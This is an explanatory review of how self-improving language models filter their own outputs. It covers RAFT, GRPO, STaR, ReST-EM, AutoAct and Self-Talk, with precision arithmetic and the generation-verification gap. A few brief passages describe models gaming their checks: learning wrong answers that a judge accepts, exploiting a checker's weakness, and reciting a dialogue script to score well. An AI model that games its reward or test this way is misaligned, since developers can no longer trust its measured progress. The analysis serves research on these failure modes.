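# Metric-based and metric-free filtering in self-improving language models

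## How a model trains on its own filtered outputs

In self-improvement, a language model is trained on a selection of its own outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token, and writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Because the drawing is random, ten attempts at the same question usually produce several different answers, some better than others. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make a chosen text more likely. Training on only the better answers should therefore make the model give similar answers more often.

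Developers want to train models on their own filtered outputs because human-written examples are expensive. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, add that human feedback may carry little new information once a model nears human ability in a field. Their definition of self-improvement requires the process to run without continuing human annotation, but allows outside checkers, teacher models or scoring models. The term therefore doesn't specify what selects the outputs, although much of what the model learns depends on it.

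### One round of the loop

The plainest version goes by the name of rejection sampling fine-tuning, or RAFT. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe a procedure that most other versions share:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample several outputs for each from the current model. Each output is a candidate.
2. Run a filter over the candidates and keep only those that pass.
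3. Fine-tune the model on the kept candidates, which means adjusting its parameters to make those texts more probable.
4. Start again with the updated model.

In the RAFT experiments, each round used 1,024 mathematics problems with four candidate solutions per problem. A program compared each final answer with a reference answer whose correctness did not depend on the model. RAFT trained the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only on its own solutions, and its average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3%.

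Versions of this loop differ most in their filters, but they also differ in other details. For example, STaR, an early version, retrains the original model in each round instead of the latest one. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a loop without reference answers, in which the model writes both the questions and the answers. To remove badly posed questions, the model solves each one again in a fresh context, and the loop keeps only those that get the same answer. A further step samples several lines of reasoning, measures how often they agree, and drops the questions that the model being trained can already solve.

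Any filter needs some acceptable outputs to keep. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a right answer to a prompt, training on right answers makes no progress on that prompt, however sophisticated the algorithm.

### A reward of 0 or 1 is a filter

Much of this training is called reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a numerical reward and the update raises the expected reward. When a checking program assigns the reward, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). With a reward of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning is nearly the same as filtering.

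The oldest algorithm of the family, REINFORCE, handles a candidate y, sampled for a prompt x, like this:

change in parameters ∝ R(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning on y takes a step in that direction, and REINFORCE takes the same step when the reward R is 1. If R is 0, the product is zero and the candidate has no effect, as if a filter had removed it. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats RAFT-type methods as a special case of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 or 0.

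Let p be the chance that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Davis and Recht show that REINFORCE maximizes the average of p over all prompts, that rejection sampling maximizes something close to the average of log p, and that GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, maximizes something close to the average of the arcsine of √p. All three functions rise with p, but their slopes differ, so the methods give different weight to difficult prompts. Under REINFORCE, a small gain in p counts equally on a prompt that the model gets right 10% of the time and on one that it gets right half the time. The same gain counts five times as much on the harder prompt under rejection sampling, and about 1.7 times as much under GRPO. Davis and Recht see no theoretical reason to prefer either rescaling of p to p itself.

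Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, define the ideal end point of this process as the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers kept in their original proportions. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. The ideal model would use A 75% of the time and B 25%. Fine-tuning on filtered samples from the starting model trains the model to cover both methods but may leave some probability on wrong answers. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on A and may lose B.

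### What happens to the discarded candidates

Fine-tuning on kept outputs ignores everything else. Most reinforcement learning in current use does not, because it also makes the rejected candidates less likely.

GRPO, for example, samples a group of candidates from the model for one prompt. It weights each candidate by subtracting the group's average reward from the candidate's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight candidates is right, the average reward is 0.125, so the right candidate gets a weight of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. The update then makes the right candidate more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, or all eight right, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing directly to the update. Hard prompts often produce groups with no right candidate. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning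 Boundary*, calculates that this happens 92% of the time for a group of eight when the prompt has a 1% success rate.

A filter's mistakes do more harm with GRPO than with fine-tuning. When a filter rejects a correct candidate (a false rejection), fine-tuning only loses a good example, but GRPO can train the model away from it.

Seeing what the pushing down achieves requires two measures of success, pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the chance that a single output is right, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k outputs is right. For a problem with success chance p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so it can be high even when pass@1 is tiny. For example, a 1% chance per attempt gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Pass@1 matters to a user who reads one answer, while pass@k at large k matters when a program can check many attempts and pick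 out a good one.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the training signal into rewards for right candidates and penalties for wrong ones, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each alone. Training only on rewards improved pass@1, but pass@k fell below the untrained model's once k passed 8. Training only on penalties improved on or roughly matched the untrained model at every k up to 256, and often did as well as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that token probabilities must sum to one. Raising the probability of the tokens in one right solution lowers the probability of all the alternatives, including the opening words of other right solutions. Lowering the probability of a wrong token raises the probabilities of the alternatives roughly in proportion to what they were before.

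Results from Xiong and colleagues seem to contradict this. An improved RAFT, still trained only on right candidates, averaged 56.1% against 56.3% for GRPO. On a smaller Llama model, it scored 27.6%, against 24.2% for plain REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for wrong answers. The paper attributes most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE to skipping prompts where every candidate is wrong. But its scores measure pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt, and Zhu and colleagues also found that training on right answers alone can work by that measure. Xiong and colleagues also saw the variety of outputs shrink quickly under RAFT, and GRPO overtook it later in training. The two papers are fairly consistent if rejected candidates matter less for single-attempt accuracy than for keeping outputs varied.

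It is harder to settle whether such training adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. Zhou attributes falling pass@k to problems that the starting model rarely solved, on which training makes the model commit to a wrong approach before enough correct candidates turn up. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the starting model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, even though pass@256 tends to fall overall. A falling pass@k is therefore poor evidence that the model learned nothing new. Zero successes in 256 attempts also does not prove that the starting model could not solve a problem, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

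### Metric-based and metric-free filters

All of this takes the filter's verdict as given. Tao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models*, sort filters by how they reach that verdict. Metric-based filters assess outputs with external metrics, and metric-free filters do without them. Their examples are these:

| Family | Method | What the filter checks |
|---|---|---|
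| Metric-based | ReST-EM | Whether the answer is correct, as a yes-or-no reward |
| Metric-based | AutoAct | F1 score and accuracy; it keeps only action sequences with exactly correct answers |
| Metric-based | Self-Talk | How many subgoals a dialogue completes |
| Metric-based | Self-Instruct | Whether a new instruction overlaps too much with existing ones |
| Metric-free | Self-Consistency | Whether several lines of reasoning reach the same final answer |
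| Metric-free | LMSI | The same agreement, as a way to choose training data |
| Metric-free | Self-Verification | Whether the model can work back from its answer to a condition in the question |
| Metric-free | CodeT | Whether a program passes generated tests and agrees with other sampled programs |

According to the survey, metric-free filters are more flexible and adaptable because they need no external metric, but it can be hard to design an internal measure that accurately reflects the quality of an output.

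"Metric-free" is a loose name. If seven out of ten samples end in the answer 42, the agreement rate is 0.7, and a filter that requires at least 0.6 is using a metric in any ordinary sense. Yang and colleagues use "metric" in almost the opposite way, since their "metric-guided scoring" includes the model's own loss and perplexity, which measure how improbable a text is under the model, as well as scores from outside evaluators.

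It is more useful to classify filters by where their information about correctness comes from. A filter is metric-based if something outside the model could overrule the answer the model consistently gives. For example, if every sample gives 41 and the correct answer is 42, comparison with a reference answer exposes the error, but an agreement rate cannot, because the samples all agree.

*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues more generally that a system that generates its own training data has no internal criterion for telling good data from bad, so the selecting signal must come from outside. It argues that adding a second model as a checker is not enough, because the two models can drift into tacit cooperation. This is persuasive as a case that internal filtering cannot guarantee good data, but it goes too far as a case that such filtering isn't useful. A model's most frequent answer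 is often right, and a filter can exploit that without any guarantee.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) classify rewards that need no human labels in a way that depends much more on their source. They call a reward intrinsic if it comes from the model's own token probabilities or from agreement among its samples, and external if it comes from unlabelled text or from a checking procedure, such as running a program or using a proof checker. For most methods, this classification gives the same result as Tao and colleagues' division.

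### Four filters that are hard to place

When a model writes the tests for its own code, the interpreter is external and accurately shows whether the program crashed and what it returned, but the expected results come from the model. If the model misreads "sort in descending order" as ascending, it may write a wrong program and matching wrong tests, and the program will pass. Tao and colleagues list CodeT as metric-free, which seems right as far as the meaning of the task is concerned. He and colleagues count program execution as external, and one of their examples is Absolute Zero, a system that creates its reference solutions by executing code. These classifications are compatible because the information is external if the interpreter computes the expected result, but internal if the model predicts it, even when the interpreter runs the test.

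The overlap rule in Self-Instruct removes near-duplicates using ROUGE-L, a standard formula based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The formula does not depend on the model, so the filter is technically metric-based. But it keeps or removes a text based on how new its wording is, regardless of whether the text is correct. The rule keeps the data varied, and it should be used with a correctness filter, either metric-based or metric-free.

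A reward model is a neural network trained on examples, usually human judgements, to score outputs it has not seen before. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling with this kind of filter, in which the reward model scores the candidates and fine-tuning uses only the top ones. A reward model can correct the policy (the model in training) on the kinds of error its examples covered, but beyond them it extrapolates. It counts as metric-based because it carries outside information, though its status is less secure than a reference answer's because that information is second-hand. The classification depends on who supplied the labels, not on which network learned from them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes under "self-reward" some rewards that a model learns from labelled data, and these also contain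 outside information. A reward model trained only on the policy's own judgements would contain no outside information.

The classifications do conflict when a model judges its own answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) counts a model's checks on its own reasoning as intrinsic feedback, while He and colleagues count self-verification as external. They test it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and argue that checking a solution is far easier than finding one. That is a good reason to expect a reliable verdict, but the verdict still comes from the model. A model that computes 7 × 8 as 54 can make the same mistake in its solution and its check. Their own results also suggest this dependence on the model, since an untuned base model learned with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another, whereas a calculator would have returned the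 same verdict either way. Self-judgement is therefore metric-free when filters are classified by the source of the verdict, though it may well be better than other metric-free filters.

### What is in dispute

The disagreements about metric-free filters concern flexibility, bias and overrating. The filters appeal mainly because they promise to work where nobody has a reference answer or a test. But voting needs answers that a program can extract and compare, and many general tasks offer none, as He and colleagues note. On bias, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that when one model both generates and judges, the loop may amplify its systematic errors. How often and how fast that happens is an open question. Overrating means that a model scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. This harms a filter that keeps the top-scoring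 candidates if wrong candidates' scores are inflated more than right ones' are. Uniform inflation would leave the ranking unchanged.

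## What a filter does to the training data

Metric-based and metric-free filters change the training data by the same arithmetic. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, and suppose the filter keeps a share a of the right candidates and a share b of the wrong ones. The right candidates that survive make up pa of the original pool, and the surviving wrong ones make up (1 − p)b. Precision, the share of kept candidates that are right, is therefore

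precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by a gives a precision of p / (p + (1 − p)b/a). The denominator is less than 1, and precision therefore exceeds p, exactly when a is greater than b. Even a poor filter improves the data if it keeps right candidates at a higher rate than wrong ones.

How much it improves them varies widely. Here are three illustrative filters, each applied to 1,000 candidates of which 400 are right (p = 0.4):

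| Filter | a | b | Right kept | Wrong kept | Total kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 0.95 | 0.02 | 380 | 12 | 392 | 97% |
| Fair self-judge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 320 | 120 | 440 | 73% |
| Lenient self-judge | 0.9 | 0.7 | 360 | 420 | 780 | 46% |

The lenient judge keeps more right candidates than the fair one, but its selection is only slightly cleaner than the unfiltered pool.

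The formula is simpler in odds, the number of right candidates per wrong one. A filter multiplies the odds by a/b (*Odds Law*, 2026). For the fair judge, a/b is 4, so odds of 400 to 600 become 320 to 120. A second filter multiplies the odds again, provided its errors are independent of the first filter's, both among right candidates and among wrong ones. Two independent fair judges would reach 91% precision.

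Language models used as judges are rarely that independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. When errors repeat like this, a majority vote among judge calls can make the data worse. Suppose a judge accepts any right candidate 80% of the time. Suppose also that 30% of the wrong candidates are plausible, and that the judge accepts each of these 60% of the time and always rejects the rest. One call gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.18. A majority over very many calls pushes a to 1 and b to 0.3, so at p = 0.4 precision falls from 75% to 69%. Iyengar proves that, in general, voting lowers precision when it raises b by a larger factor than a. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

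Measured error rates show why b deserves more attention than a. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its a/b ratio is about 2.5, which gives 62% precision at p = 0.4. The survey also cites a reward model that rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2% of wrong ones. This model discards far more right answers, but its ratio is about 30, and its precision at the same p would be 95%. The comparison somewhat favors the reward model because its test used artificially corrupted wrong answers, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

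For reinforcement learning with GRPO, the difference a − b matters as well as the ratio. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO mathematically and finds that accuracy rises when the difference is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. A smaller positive difference slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy. Experiments on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards showed the same reversal at zero. By this analysis, a model would still improve when trained with the lenient judge, whose difference is 0.2. But the result assumes that the judge's errors are random, and a model in training may learn to produce wrong answers that its judge accepts.

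### When most candidates are wrong

Precision also depends on p, which the filter does not control. If the prompts are harder and only 50 of 1,000 candidates are right, the fair self-judge keeps 40 right candidates and 190 wrong ones, and its precision drops from 73% to 17%. The judge is as good as before, but wrong candidates now outnumber right ones by 19 to 1. On the same prompts, the answer check's precision falls to 71% and the lenient judge's to 6%. Halving the fair judge's false acceptances would raise its precision to 30%, while eliminating its false rejections would raise it only to 21%.

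Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, looked for this effect in mathematics. They sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and kept those whose final answers matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure, and three mathematics PhDs reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each group. The reviewers judged 28% to be wrong where it took two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Many of the wrong solutions had the right answer but faulty reasoning. With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is hard to explain that way. The results can't show how much of the rise comes from a lower p and how much from a higher b, because hard problems may also lead to more lucky guesses.

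Sampling more candidates doesn't raise precision. Let s = pa + (1 − p)b be the chance that the filter accepts a given candidate. Iyengar shows that if a system draws N candidates for a prompt and picks one of the accepted ones at random, its chance of picking a right one is

(1 − (1 − s)^N) × pa/s

The first factor is the chance that the filter accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. The second is the precision, which stays fixed. For the fair judge at p = 0.05, eight candidates give a 15% chance of a correct pick, and adding more can't raise it above 17%.

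### Strictness and the amount of data

Many filters produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold. Raising it lowers both a, the share of good examples kept, and b, the share of bad examples kept. The dataset shrinks, but it gets cleaner if b falls by a larger factor than a.

Suppose a stricter threshold changes the fair judge from a = 0.8, b = 0.2 to a = 0.4, b = 0.04. At p = 0.4, its precision rises from 73% to 87%, but it keeps only 184 of 1,000 candidates instead of 440. With four candidates per prompt, the share of prompts that keep at least one right candidate falls from 79% to 50%.

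Doubling the candidates to eight per prompt brings that coverage back to 75%, but requires twice as much sampling and judging. The stricter judge then keeps as many right candidates as the original did, and only 48 wrong ones instead of 120. Lee and Liang (2026) saw this interaction in *Self-Verified Distillation*, where a model filtered its own solutions and stricter checking could leave too little to train on when there were few candidates per question.

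Extra candidates have a drawback if the developer uses them to add prompts that previously had no accepted candidates. Most of these prompts have a low p, so their accepted candidates are the least reliable. Rao and colleagues trained a Llama model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Going from 2 samples per problem to 16 tripled the number of pairs, from 5,246 to 16,241, but the average benchmark score fell from 21.7 to 20.7. Lucky guesses are one explanation. Another, which Rao and colleagues also give, is that learning a solution the model almost never produces requires a larger and less stable change to the model. Either way, it seems better to use extra samples for a stricter filter than for adding prompts the model almost never solves.

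A filter can also drop whole prompts. Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, run the programs a model samples for each problem and group them by output. If the programs scatter over many groups, the model probably has no reliable solution, and the method discards the problem. It also discards problems on which all the programs agree, because it trains on contrasts between programs.

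No single threshold is best in every case. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), small models learned addition partly from their own unfiltered answers. For models with less than 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, adding more of those answers made performance worse, so volume did not make up for poor quality. For better models, the effect of quantity was unclear. In ordinary pretraining, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds that the best share of text to keep grows with the fourth root of training compute, so 10,000 times more compute favours keeping ten times the share. That filter ranks documents by their relevance to target tasks, so the result may not apply to filtering out wrong answers.

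Raising the threshold stops helping if some wrong candidates score as high as the best right ones. Iyengar shows that as the number of candidates grows, the precision of always picking the top-scoring one approaches the precision at the very top of the score range. If a judge gives its highest score to confident mistakes, even the strictest threshold will keep them.

### The tilt toward easy prompts

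Even a perfect filter changes how much the model learns from each prompt. Suppose the model solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the developer samples 100 candidates for each. A perfect filter keeps 90 from the first and 10 from the second. If the developer pools them, the easy prompt has nine times the weight of the hard one.

This is consistent with Davis and Recht's finding that rejection sampling favours hard prompts more than REINFORCE does, because in their analysis every prompt contributes the same number of right candidates, and training raises the average of log p. If the developer instead pools every candidate that passes, each prompt's influence is multiplied by its own p, and the first training step raises the average of p, as REINFORCE does.

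Datasets filtered with reference answers tilt strongly toward easy problems. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used set of filtered solutions to competition problems. The hardest of five levels had the most problems in the original set, but 51.1% of them had no surviving solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the filtered data. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counted how often a model trained on each science question over ten rounds of self-improvement. It trained on hard questions once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. On average across six datasets, 72.4% of the questions in the least-used quarter were still there three rounds later.

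The tilt can grow from round to round, because a model that trains on easy prompts gets better at them and produces more passing candidates. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi et al., 2025) reports this in models that reason about images. Over five rounds, questions that the model always answered correctly took up a growing share of the data. Answers to the hardest questions also shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens, which left little room for the longer reasoning such questions need.

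The obvious remedy is to give hard prompts more attempts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses successive budgets of 2, 10 and 100 samples as problems get harder. Tong and colleagues tried two versions, one that collected the same number of right solutions for every problem and one that collected more for harder problems. Both beat ordinary rejection sampling with about the same amount of data (590,000 examples), so quantity does not explain the gain. But they trained models on solutions written by a different model, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-improvement. Guo and colleagues trained a model on its own answers. Capping the easy questions, repeating answers to hard ones or resampling the hard ones raised the average score by about one to two points over the ordinary loop's 41.0.

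Rebalancing lowers precision when the filter is imperfect. For the two prompts above, the fair self-judge keeps 72 right candidates and 2 wrong ones from the easy prompt, and 8 right and 18 wrong from the hard prompt. The pooled data are 80% right, but precision on the hard prompt is only 31%. Giving both prompts equal weight lowers overall precision to 64%. Koh and colleagues found a similar effect even with reference answers. Favouring harder questions increased the rate of right answers with flawed reasoning by 9% on average, according to GPT-4o's labels. Their method therefore mixes in easier questions while the model is still weak.

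### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put this arithmetic in a general form that also covers graded scores. Let f(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to output y for prompt x, let û(x, y) be the verifier's score, and let w be a rule that turns scores into weights of zero or more. The reweighted distribution is

f[w(û)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(û(x, y))

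where the sign ∝ means that the probabilities for each prompt are rescaled to sum to one. Rejection sampling is the case in which w is 1 for scores at or above a threshold and 0 below it. With a perfect verifier, this gives the ideal end point that Kruszewski and colleagues describe.

Write J(f) for the average true quality of the model's outputs over all prompts. The generation-verification gap is the rise in that average when the verifier's weights are applied:

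gap = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

For a single prompt with right and wrong answers, the gap is precision minus p, which equals p(1 − p)(a − b)/s. It is positive when a exceeds b. The factor p(1 − p) is zero when every candidate is right or every candidate is wrong, so filtering achieves nothing on those prompts. The fair judge's gap is 33 points at p = 0.4, but 12 points at p = 0.05 and 7 points at p = 0.9.

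In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same quantity, which they call "verifier gain" and define as precision minus the solver's accuracy over a dataset. They tested it on 144 solver-verifier pairs, sampling answers until the verifier accepted one. Verifier gain predicted the improvement in accuracy better with up to ten attempts than with up to three.

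But pooling can inflate such a figure. In the two-prompt example, accuracy is 50% before filtering and the pooled precision is 80%, an apparent gain of 30 points. Song and colleagues' gap, which weights each prompt equally, is only 14 points. The other 16 points come from replacing hard prompts with easy ones, which doesn't improve the model's answers to either prompt.

The absolute gap is also awkward for comparing models, because a model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap. For each prompt, they divide the rise in quality by the largest rise possible, and then average over prompts:

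relative gap = average over x of (quality after reweighting − quality before) / (maximum quality − quality before)

The fair judge closes 13% of the gap to perfection at p = 0.05, 55% at p = 0.4, and 73% at p = 0.9. This measure is sensitive to small losses on nearly solved prompts. A fall from 99% to 98% counts as −1, which would cancel a perfect result on another prompt.

Both gaps describe the filtered outputs, and the model still has to learn from them. Let ε be the largest possible difference between the trained model's average quality and that of the reweighted distribution. Then

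J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε

The lenient judge's gap at p = 0.4 is 6 points, so an update error of 8 points would remove the guarantee of improvement. With the fair judge, the guaranteed improvement would still be about 25 points after the same error. Pooled training can increase the error on hard prompts because they supply the fewest examples.

The trained model can also do better than the bound suggests, for reasons unrelated to the filter. Song and colleagues found that some models improved by more than the gap in the first round because they had learned to put answers in the format the benchmark required. Comparing accuracy before and after training mixes this effect with the filter's contribution, so Song and colleagues measure the gap on the filtered outputs.

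## Filtering by external metrics, and where the metrics err

Most metric-based filters started from datasets that included answers, so a program could compare a model's outputs with those answers and sort the outputs without human review. Later methods extended the idea to tasks without an answer key and used another standard of comparison.

### STaR

Language models often answer better after writing out their reasoning, but in 2022 there was little written reasoning to train them on. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own. They needed a set of questions with known answers, about ten worked examples, and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Each round went as follows:

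1. The model writes a line of reasoning, called a rationale, and an answer for every question.
2. The filter keeps each rationale whose answer matches the reference answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now gives the right answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. The filter keeps it if it ends in the right answer.
4. The original model trains on both sets of rationales, with the hints deleted, as if it had found every answer unaided.

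The hints are there because the plain loop stalls on questions that the model never solves.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when given only worked examples. Training it to answer without reasoning raised this to 60.0%. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger. Hints also sped up learning in arithmetic, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. They made little difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them. Hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the GSM8K training questions.

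Even with hints, the starting model needs some ability. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not get the loop going even on arithmetic.

### ReST and ReST-EM

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) followed in 2023. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) summarizes its two steps. In the Grow step, the language model writes several outputs per prompt. In the Improve step, a reward model ranks and filters them, and the language model trains on those that remain. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the reward model as a learned stand-in for human preferences.

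Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, replaced the learned score with a yes-or-no check of correctness and called the result ReST-EM. ReST runs several Improve steps on each batch, raising the threshold each time. When every score is 0 or 1, all thresholds in between select the same candidates, so ReST-EM needs only one step. It also leaves out human-written outputs and restarts from the base model in every round. In a comparison on programming problems, restarting gave about the same accuracy on the training task as continuing from the latest model, and much better accuracy on a different programming benchmark.

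"EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method, and it explains why the loop should work at all. Let s be the chance that the checker accepts an output from the model π for a given prompt. Let q be any distribution that covers only accepted outputs. With yes-or-no rewards, the argument by Singh and colleagues reduces to

log s ≥ −KL(q ‖ π)

where KL is a standard measure of how far q is from π, and is zero when the two are the same. Sampling from the model and discarding the rejects gives samples from one particular q, the model's own distribution restricted to accepted outputs. For that q the two sides are equal. Fine-tuning on the samples then moves π closer to q, which raises the right-hand side, and log s has to rise with it. In the ideal case, therefore, no round can lower the average of log s over the training prompts.

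This guarantee covers only the training problems, and s counts everything the checker accepts, right or wrong. If the checker has a weakness, the loop will just as reliably increase how often the model exploits it.

The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem. Singh and colleagues checked the mathematics solutions against reference answers and the programs against test cases. They kept at most ten accepted solutions per problem to limit the bias toward easy problems.

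Accuracy on MATH test problems rose by 5.94 points for a smaller model and 6.34 for the largest, and the gains on APPS were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The largest model reached 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%. Fresh samples from an improved model therefore seem to help more than extra samples from the old one. However, the differences are small and probably come from single runs. In another test, training on 4,000 questions did slightly worse than training on 2,000, which Singh and colleagues attributed to random variation.

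On APPS, a second round lowered test accuracy even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising, a result the guarantee does not rule out. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had less than a third as many problems as MATH.

Two further results favour training on filtered outputs. Singh and colleagues found that, for about 5,000 MATH questions, a model learned more from one of its own solutions per question than from one human-written solution. They suspect its own solutions are closer to what it would naturally write. Training also raised pass@k at every k they tried, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding only right answers lowered it beyond k = 8. Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model, which may have preserved more variety, but the two studies' models and training methods differ too much to compare the results directly.

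### AutoAct

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, and a record of its steps is a trajectory. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AutoAct*, trained agents to answer questions this way and filtered the trajectories by their final answers. For multiple-choice science questions the score was plain accuracy. For HotpotQA, where the answer is usually a short name or phrase, it was F1, which gives partial credit for shared words:

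F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "Paris" and the agent answers "Paris, France", the F1 score is 2/3. AutoAct kept only trajectories with a score of exactly 1, so it would have discarded this correct answer along with the wrong ones.

The filter made a large difference. The full system, built on Llama-2-70B, scored 48.47 on HotpotQA and 78.61 on the science questions. Without fine-tuning, the scores were 32.84 and 61.94. Fine-tuning on unfiltered trajectories gave 32.51 and 59.17, slightly worse than no fine-tuning.

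Tao and colleagues list AutoAct as metric-based, which is only partly right. The user supplies a few example questions with answers, and the model writes many more of both. AutoAct removes duplicates and badly formatted items, but it does not check whether the new answers are true. For most training questions, the F1 score therefore compares the agent's answer with another answer by the same model. The comparison still carries some outside information, because the agent used tools and the model wrote the reference answers without them. AutoAct keeps a trajectory if the two answers agree. That seems to have been enough here, since the final scores come from real test questions, but the filter would not catch a mistake that the model makes in both answers because the tools do not correct it.

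### Self-Talk

Conversations have no single right answer, so *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues, 2024) scores their progress through a script. One model played a client and another played an agent, such as a shopkeeper or a doctor, who was supposed to work through a fixed series of questions. A program counted a step as completed when the agent's words were similar enough to the scripted question, as measured by ROUGE-L, the word-overlap formula that Self-Instruct also uses. The automatic count had a correlation of 0.67 with the researchers' hand labels on 50 conversations.

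They generated about 9,000 conversations, trained the agent on different selections, and tested each version on 100 new ones:

| Training data | Share discarded | Average steps completed | Conversations finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 2.15 | 26% |
| All conversations | 0% | 2.22 | 29% |
| Random tenth | 90% | 2.15 | 24% |
| At least 5 steps | 92% | 2.41 | 32% |
| At least 6 steps | 98% | 2.11 | 22% |
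| Top 5% by share of steps | 95% | 2.54 | 36% |
| Top 1% by share of steps | 99% | 2.31 | 29% |

Moderately strict filters did best, and the strictest ones left too little data. With only 100 test conversations, even the rise from 26% to 36% of conversations finished could be chance. A more basic problem is that the same count selected the training data and graded the result. An agent that learned to recite the script without listening would score well in both selection and grading.

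Ulmer and colleagues therefore asked nine people to rate conversations. Two filters had looked best by the automatic count, but the raters confirmed the gain from only one, the top-5% filter, which beat the other versions on all but one of their questions. The five-step filter's agent did no better than the baselines, or did worse, on success, following the script and overall quality.

### Self-Instruct

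*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 examples from a pool of 175 human-written tasks and had it write new tasks along with their answers. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. Simple rules also removed instructions of unsuitable length, tasks that mentioned images, and identical inputs with conflicting outputs. About 52,000 instructions remained.

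None of these rules tests whether an answer is right. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable, and 54% of the examples were valid in every part.

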